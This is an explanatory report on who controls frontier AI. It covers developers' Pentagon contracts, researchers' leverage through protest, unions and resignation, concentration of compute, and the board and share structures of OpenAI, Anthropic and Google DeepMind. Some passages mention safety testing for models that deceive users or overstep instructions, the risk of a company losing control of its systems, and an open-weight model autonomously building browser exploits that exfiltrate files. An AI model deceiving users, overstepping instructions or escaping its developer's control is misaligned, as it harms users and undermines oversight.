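# Who controls frontier AI development, and whether the researchers who build it can shape its use

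## The decisions at stake and the people who can influence them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model can write software, summarise a contract, interpret an image or carry out a long task on a computer, and its maker may sell the same model to students, banks and armed forces. The field moves quickly, so a model that led it a year ago may no longer be at the frontier. Few companies can train a frontier model. In the United States they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose unit Google DeepMind builds Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI. Such companies are commonly called developers.

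Developers depend on specialist researchers, some of whom object to how their employers use the results. The sharpest disputes concern military use. In 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025) pressed developers to accept an "all lawful uses" term, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the developer. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), a report in Fortune. Hundreds of Google employees opposed their company's deal, but it went ahead. How much influence they could have had depends partly on the stage in a model's life at which the decision was made.

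### From chips to a customer's use

Developing a frontier model first requires money and compute, the computing power used to train and run it, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training a single model can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI. Executives decide how much to spend, and the board usually approves the largest commitments. Investors decide whether to supply the money and on what conditions. Unless the developer owns its data centres, as Google does, a cloud supplier decides how much capacity to rent out and at what price. Governments decide which countries may buy the best chips. Research staff estimate how much compute a planned model needs and argue over how to divide it between projects, but they seldom attend the financing talks.

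Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing and other data, as software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. In post-training, researchers reward the answers and actions they want, which gives the model much of its manner, its skill at long tasks and its tendency to refuse certain requests. Executives set the goals and divide the compute between teams. Researchers make most of the remaining choices. They select data, run the experiments that determine which methods go into the expensive final run, and diagnose failures. The Brookings author argues that even fairly new hires can affect which features get priority.

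Staff have the most say over how models are designed, but this gives them only limited influence over how the models are used. Someone who makes a model better at reading images cannot tell whether it will later be used on medical scans or drone footage. A Google DeepMind researcher described a similar worry to Nolan, that improvements made for good purposes might serve very different ones, with too little oversight.

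Safety researchers then test whether the model can help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, and whether it deceives its users or oversteps its instructions. They also build safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Outside evaluators may run their own tests, usually on access terms that the developer has agreed to. Executives then judge whether the results are good enough for release, at some companies together with a board committee. The people who know the results best therefore advise on the release but don't decide it. Even the Brookings piece, which rates researchers' power very highly, concedes that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone.

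Executives also decide when to release a model, to whom and in what form. Most leading American developers keep the weights on servers they control, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. This lets the developer watch for misuse, adjust the filters and cut off customers. If a developer instead releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them without its permission, and it permanently loses those powers over the published version. Governments may also intervene at this stage by asking for early access or restricting exports. Researchers document the model's abilities and risks, and can argue for delaying its release.

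The next stage is the sale. Ordinary customers accept the developer's standard rules of use, but large customers negotiate with its executives, lawyers, and sales and policy staff, usually without researchers present. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* is an account by Alex Turner, then a research scientist at the company, who had spent months campaigning against the deal. He says he learned that the contract had been signed through a group on the messaging app Signal, and that Google never announced it internally.

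A contract can also undo safety researchers' earlier work. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that the deal's terms require Google to remove any technical safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful.

Finally, the customer decides what to do with the model and adds its own data, instructions and tools. If the model runs on the developer's servers, some of the developer's staff can look for signs of misuse. They cannot do this on an air-gapped classified network, which is cut off from the public internet. In an April 2026 letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, Google employees warned that harmful uses could occur on such networks "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", The Next Web reported. Military commanders and officials make the decisions on these networks, and most researchers never see this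 step.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaint, argument or protest, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes members put off leaving and so gives them more reason to speak up. Managers take a complaint more seriously from someone who could plausibly leave. But where leaving is very easy, the members who care most may go first, and the organisation loses their criticism.

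In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) used Hirschman's idea of voice to explain campaigns by AI researchers between 2013 and 2019. Staff at AI developers have five main means of influence, most of which fit this idea fairly well.

Researchers can try to persuade management privately, which carries little risk but is easy to ignore. Turner drew up a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms for a Pentagon deal and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. After more junior people did a first review, the senior staff never got back to him. A petition makes the objection collective and shows management how many people share it, but signatures alone put little pressure on management unless the signatories might take further action.

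A union gives employees a permanent means of collective voice and can also organise strikes. When Google DeepMind staff sought a union in May 2026, their plans included possible "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini, according to Fortune (2026). A strike falls between Hirschman's categories of exit and voice, because the employer temporarily loses the employees' work but the employees intend to stay.

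Resignation is a form of exit, and a researcher who publicly explains the reasons for leaving also uses voice. Threatening to resign is a form of voice that has force because the researcher could leave. Turner wanted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign over the Pentagon contract. Turner guesses that Dean never did, but doesn't know.

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. It is also a form of voice, but disclosure to a regulator or journalist bypasses management, and a person can do it before or after leaving.

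Researchers often stay for reasons that have little to do with loyalty to the company. Joe Benton's *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) describes safety researchers who feel caught between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which risks taking part in enormous harm. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urges researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, but grants that insiders have far more information and resources for doing some good than the public does. Some researchers also stay for money, notably unvested equity, the promised shares that an employee loses by leaving before a set date.

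### Stopping a use, changing its terms, informing outsiders

Staff may be able to stop a use of AI, change its terms, or inform outsiders about it. Arguments about researchers' power often treat these three abilities as one, but staff may have some of them and not others in a single case.

The usual example of stopping a use is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. The protest ended Google's part in the programme, but the Pentagon remained free to find other suppliers. By May 2026 these were easy to find, since Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted contract terms similar to those of OpenAI, xAI and Google, as Nolan reported. One company's withdrawal may be a success for a researcher who wants to avoid contributing to the system, but it may achieve very little if the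 aim is that nobody builds it.

Changing the terms is a smaller goal and can look easier. OpenAI's Pentagon deal provoked dissent among staff and boycotts by customers. The chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologised for the deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. It is hard to say how much influence employees had, because customers were protesting at the same time. The kind of term employees win also matters. Google's agreement says its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Even a binding limit does little if nobody outside the customer's network can check whether the customer keeps to it.

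Researchers who cannot stop a project, change its contract or persuade their employer may still give legislators, courts or the press the information they need to act. Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. He thinks informing outsiders matters a great deal, because a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. However, people can disclose only what they know. News of Google's likely Pentagon deal leaked before the signing, which gave employees time to organise a letter against it. But DeepMind researchers without access to the classified network could not leak what officials do with Gemini on it.

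### The dispute over researchers' leverage

Leverage here means the ability to change an employer's decision by harming the employer or credibly threatening to. Belfield defines bargaining power similarly, as how much each side can hurt the other by failing to agree and how well it can bear its own losses. Much of the disagreement about AI researchers' leverage comes from people focusing on different parts of this definition.

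Those who think researchers constrain their employers start from the scarcity of researchers. Belfield quotes Hassabis, himself an employer, as saying that "researchers individually have a lot of power". One technologist told the Brookings author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, a number that has since grown. The author thinks losing staff could be fatal to a developer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that the most sought-after people move readily between rival developers, so they can leave one without giving up frontier work.

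Recent reporting also suggests that employees can influence company decisions. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) covers the internal messages behind the staff's pressure on Brockman. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that what OpenAI sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions.

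Those who take the opposing view point to what researchers lose by leaving. They can forfeit shares and a very large salary, and those who move to a university or a small non-profit usually give up the compute that frontier research needs. The company's leaders still control the training budget, and other people will fill the vacancy. An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher, speaking to Nolan about the Pentagon contract, wanted colleagues to use "the little leverage that exists" to get more transparency, a more modest goal than cancelling the deal. A former Google employee who had resigned over Project Maven told her that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that Google had made organising harder by shutting many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, sees some evidence that workers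 now resist military projects less than before, but still argues that they can shape what companies build.

Some of this conflict arises because "researchers" covers both a handful of people whom rival companies would hire immediately and a much larger number who are easier to replace. Turner could not stop Google's contract, but he believes Dean could have. The two camps also rely on different kinds of decision. Curi's clearest examples are political donations and positions on legislation, which a company can reverse without giving up a customer. The pessimists mostly have in mind a contract with the US government. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products.

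## The concentration of chips, money and leading models

A developer's refusal to supply a customer has less effect when the customer has other suppliers, as the Pentagon did after Project Maven. How many suppliers it could turn to today depends on who owns the chips, who can pay for more of them and who has the best models. A few cloud companies own most of the chips and rent many of them to the developers of the best models. Leads are usually short, and some developers with far fewer chips have stayed within a few months of the best models.

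### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, spending and capabilities. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of the TPUv7, a Google-designed chip that performs about 2.3 times as many basic operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is approximate, since chips also differ in memory and in how stable their software is.

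Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). They are known as hyperscalers because of the scale of their data centres. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies together had just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

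Economists often summarise such figures with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of every company in a market. With shares in percentages, the index runs from almost zero for a market of very many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. One company with 20% of a market adds 400 points, while two with 10% each add 200 in total.

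Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate for each hyperscaler, and Epoch puts the world total at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Rounding slightly, the sum looks like this:

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
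| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 million | 71.25% | 1,239 |

The remaining 29% belongs to many other owners. They add almost nothing to the index if they are all very small, and at most about 144 points if none is bigger than Oracle. The index for compute ownership therefore lies between roughly 1,240 and 1,380, about the same as for a market split evenly between seven or eight companies. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, so by that standard AI compute is concentrated but not highly concentrated.

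That result depends on what one counts as the market. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and only a minority of all chips run frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, whoever owned it. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI division 1 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. The ranges are wide enough, at 1 million to 2.5 million for DeepMind, that nobody outside the companies can be sure who was ahead. If these five were the whole market, the index would be about 2,200. But five companies of equal size would score 2,000, so that figure mostly reflects the decision to count only five.

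The index also counts every owner as an independent rival, so it does not show which companies depend on others. Nvidia made most of the AI compute that the hyperscalers other than Google have bought, but an index of owners does not capture a shared supplier. It also leaves out rental contracts, although Anthropic runs partly on Google's chips while competing with Google's Gemini.

### Who pays for them

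Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The hyperscalers lead this spending, with capital budgets that have been growing by about 70% a year and now take up most of their operating profits. Developers without their own data centres rent computing power. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

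OpenAI has rented computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so some of the money a cloud company invests in a developer comes back as rent. Besides supplying and investing in Anthropic, Amazon and Google design chips it uses and compete with it.

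These links multiplied during 2026. OpenAI, which had added Google as a cloud supplier the year before, signed a cloud contract with Amazon. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. A developer with several suppliers depends less on any one of them, but almost all the large suppliers are still the same few companies. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, told Network World that hyperscalers can influence prices, terms and availability when customers have no alternative.

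Cloud companies have some control over use as well as supply. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own service. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but, according to Epoch AI, has no operational control over the compute involved. Lenders and outside investors can have a stake too, since some data centres are jointly owned or serve as collateral for loans.

### Who has the best models

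The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for general ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, then joined Fable 5.2 at the top. Google is a little behind. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, level with Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

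Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Fable 5.2's five-point jump equals about four months of progress at that rate. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence that one model is more capable than another. Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong tried six models, including the two leaders, on real tasks from Epoch's offices, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

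Models rarely hold the lead for long. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. In spring 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for just 16 days before OpenAI released o3. The lead passes mostly among a very small group of companies, which also make up most of the alternative employers for a researcher who objects to an employer's contracts.

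### Why the largest developers keep growing

The cost of developing a model is largely the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a developer with more customers can spread that cost over more sales. Epoch estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. In 2025 research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute, and the company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in total. That suggests research and development used roughly $8 billion of compute, excluding the cost of serving customers. A newcomer can save money by copying published methods, but it still has to pay for its own failed experiments.

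A newcomer with enough money may still have trouble getting chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Demand has grown faster still, and by May 2026 the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch suspects the main cause is OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been signing contracts for enormous amounts of capacity. Smaller developers must pay the higher price or wait. Google is better protected because it designs its own chips, and its manufacturing partner Broadcom doubled the compute it shipped from one quarter to the next in 2026. Chinese developers also face American export controls. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper, partly because official Nvidia shipments stopped for a time.

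Developers use revenue from sales to buy more compute. Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from current sales, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company was reportedly on course to raise its quarterly compute spending from about $3 billion to $6 billion by the second quarter. More compute lets a developer serve more customers and run more experiments, which may lead to a better model and more sales. This growth usually attracts more investment.

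Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with a hypothetical calculation, not a forecast. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute, and their stock grew a third faster each year than the world's, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch notes that once the two companies used most of the world's chips, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production did. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute every year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they still have room to grow before chip production limits them.

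A developer can also use its best models before anyone else has them. If an unreleased model is good at writing code, proposing experiments and analysing results, the developer's researchers can run more experiments with the same chips and build the next model sooner. Bogaart and colleagues say that such contributions from models could speed up progress, but they regard Fable 5.2's above-trend score as a single data point. If the effect is strong, which depends on how far research can be automated, it could turn a small lead into a large one and leave very few people in control of it.

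### How closely rivals follow

The best evidence against lasting concentration comes from open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. Other major releases since 2024 have launched about two to six months behind, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), DeepSeek-R1 (130) and the earlier Kimi K3 (95). These launch lags show no steady trend.

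Other measures give longer gaps. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, scored about as well as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on material resembling a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will handle unfamiliar work. Raschka adds that the leading developers may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models. Open models are therefore probably further behind the best existing models than comparisons with released ones suggest.

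Even so, Chinese developers have followed the leaders much more closely than their small share of the world's chips would suggest. The newsletter Interconnects described Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, as competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources. Epoch's count of Chinese companies' chips, equivalent to about a million H100s by the end of 2025, leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Smuggled chips explain only part of the developers' success, since one very uncertain estimate that Epoch cites puts them at over 100,000 in 2024. Rented capacity may explain more.

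Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, is weaker evidence that newcomers can break in, because Amazon owns about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Ergo is the best American open-weight model, and on 3 December it was 177 days behind. Its release makes the market for models more competitive but doesn't move power away from the companies that own the chips.

Open-weight models also limit what the leading companies can charge. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the top model and cost 60% as much. Mozilla makes open-source software and advocates for open-source AI, but this comparison uses an outside index and published prices. Many customers will choose the cheaper model, which leaves the leading companies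 with less money to reinvest.

The same competition weakens the effect of staff persuading a developer to refuse a customer, because the customer can instead use an open-weight model that is only a few months behind the leading models. The customer still needs chips to run that model, but far fewer than training one requires.

### Why a few months can matter

Anthropic more than tripled its projected annual revenue in one quarter. A developer that has the best model for even that long can sign customers and reserve chips that rivals will then lack. If AI speeds up research, a lead of the same length will also mean a larger gap in ability. At the recent average pace, a three-month lead is a gap of about 3.5 points on Epoch's index; at twice that pace, it would be about seven.

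In security, being first can give a company real power even if others catch up soon afterwards. Software companies often publish the code of a fix before the fix reaches their users, and an attacker can work backwards from it to find the flaw. Epoch's researchers tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this in an offline copy of the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human help. It built webpages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. Barry estimates that the best closed models had reached similar cyber ability half a year earlier. During those months, a few companies decided who could use that ability and could have given software makers time to prepare, but afterwards anyone with the hardware could try to use it.

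### Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders

Some people who worry about the pace of AI want the leading developers to agree to slow down. A common objection is that this would protect the companies that signed. They would keep their customers, chips and most profitable models, and the agreement would remove the main threat to their position, a rival with a better model. Any safety rules that came with it would cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. If the agreement covered only releases, the signatories could still use stronger models privately. Under competition law, agreements between rivals to hold back products are generally suspect, for much the same reasons.

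Supporters of a slowdown can reply that one binding only the leaders would erode their advantage. On Raschka's figures, if the leaders stopped advancing, followers who kept up their recent pace would match them in roughly two to six months. Followers might take longer without new leading models to copy, but the leaders would still lose their advantage. Supporters can also argue that there wouldn't be open competition without a slowdown either, because two companies could end up with most of the world's compute if Epoch's illustration is roughly right.

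The reply works only if followers remain free to catch up. That freedom makes a leaders-only slowdown unattractive to people who think the next generation of models is dangerous whoever builds it. An agreement to stop that generation altogether would have to bind Moonshot and Amazon as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. How far it protected the leaders would depend on what it limited. A common ceiling on model capability would let weaker developers reach the same level, and they could then compete on price. A freeze on new chips or data centres would preserve current shares of the world's compute, about a quarter of which Google holds. The freeze might not slow the leaders much at first, since, as Epoch notes, companies can go on researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

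## Who can give orders inside a developer

Owning chips lets a company train a model, but particular people decide what the company does with that model. In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive manages everyone else, including the researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have changed this arrangement so that ordinary investors do not choose most of the directors. Google has kept it, although DeepMind, the London company it bought in 2014, tried for years to get an exception.

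The same test works for every developer. Who could stop a release or a contract tomorrow, and who could dismiss that person?

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into the charter and the interests of the people the company affects. In its 2023 post *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic pointed out that this legal form lets directors put the public ahead of profit but gives the public no way to make them do so, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them.

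### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under a non-profit now called the OpenAI Foundation. By OpenAI's figures at the time, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Later share sales have diluted those stakes. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group regardless of the size of its stake, because it has special rights to appoint all the directors and replace them at any time.

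After the restructuring, Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did but had no say in who sits on the company's board. It had given up its non-voting observer seat in 2024. Its influence comes mainly from its contracts as a cloud supplier and reseller.

OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in return for their not challenging its restructuring in court. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee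 could ask for a delay, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release.

Altman, as chief executive, could stop a release or a contract. Kolter's committee could also stop a release, but it is less clear whether it could block a sale like the Pentagon deal, since its remit is the safety and security of OpenAI's systems and a contract can be objectionable for other reasons. OpenAI Group's board can dismiss Altman, and the Foundation can replace that board. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman. The Foundation has strong formal powers, but in practice its control mostly consists of one group of people supervising themselves. OpenAI's non-profit board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but took him back within five days.

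### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address a weakness it saw in public benefit corporations. The Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, and holds a special share that lets it elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, which was for the Trust to elect more directors over time. Since February 2026 the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus for the company's November share offering.

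The offering added a second centre of power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported in August that the founders would get extra votes for the first time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
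|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

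The founders' single share always decides the general vote, which fills the three board seats that the Trust does not. Anthropic warns in the filing that buyers of Class A shares generally cannot affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote". The founders' economic stake is far smaller than their share of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven owned about 240 million Class A shares before the offering, and that 847 million shares amounted to about 5% of the company. Together they therefore owned roughly a tenth of it.

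It takes four of the seven founders to decide how to vote the Class F share, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms slow outside shareholders trying to take over a board.

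Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4% after the offering, but neither can vote on general matters. As suppliers, they have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, though Zinner notes that their existence does not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

#### What the Trust can do, and who can change it

When Anthropic filed its S-1 in October, the Trust had four members and one vacancy. The four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The original five included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, but none of the current four comes from that field. *Anthropic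 Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

Accounts differ on how much power Anthropic's Trust has. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a Trust that can block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the Trust acts through the directors it elects. Under the charter in force before the offering, Anthropic also had to warn the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) presumes that the warning is meant to let the Trust's directors intervene.

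The Trust's position is less secure than its board majority suggests. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the Trust gained power. loops found no such override in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That would give Anthropic's staff an unusual formal power, but they could use it only alongside the founders and against the Trust, which is meant to check the founders.

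Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could stop a release or a contract immediately. The board could dismiss him, and the Trust's four directors could do so on their own if they agreed. But as of early October, one of those four seats had been empty since May, so the Trust had three of the six sitting directors and would lack a majority until the seat was filled. The chief executive breaks ties on the board, except where he has a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal.

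### DeepMind's lost independence

DeepMind's founders reportedly sold to Google in 2014 on the conditions that Google would not use their technology for military purposes and would set up an independent ethics board. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist who opposed the Pentagon contract, says the board met once, informally, in 2015 and then lapsed. DeepMind's leaders spent the following years negotiating for a separate legal structure, so that a single corporation would not control the most powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Demis Hassabis has since said he chose to focus on building trust with Google instead of negotiating guarantees.

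Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles and maintains that DeepMind's own principles have not changed.

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of DeepMind and became chair, and Google appointed no successor. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations from California and reports directly to Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Three engineers told Nolan that the unit was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership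 and autonomy in research.

The change may matter less for military contracts than it seems. Google signed the Pentagon deal in April, when Hassabis was still chief executive, and neither his title nor the 2014 conditions prevented it. A research unit's freedom to choose its experiments does not include the power to refuse its parent company's customers.

Kavukcuoglu could probably hold back a model, but Pichai could overrule or dismiss him. Pichai could also stop a contract. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, can dismiss Pichai. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can replace the board because their special shares give them just over half the votes. No trustee or non-profit is part of this chain of command.

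### Founder control at Meta and xAI

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair and holds about 60% of the shareholder votes. Elon Musk runs xAI's parent company, SpaceX, and holds most of its votes. Either could immediately stop a release or a contract, and in practice nobody could dismiss either of them without his agreement. Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic's founders have less control, since they must act as a group and their votes fill only three of the seven board seats.

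### How executives reorganise safety teams

Executives don't need a shareholder vote to reorganize the staff whose job is to warn them. OpenAI has reorganized such staff repeatedly. In 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than they are, and promised the team 20% of the company's compute. Fortune later reported that the team never received that much. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

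That September OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team, which had only seven employees, and moved them to other teams, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

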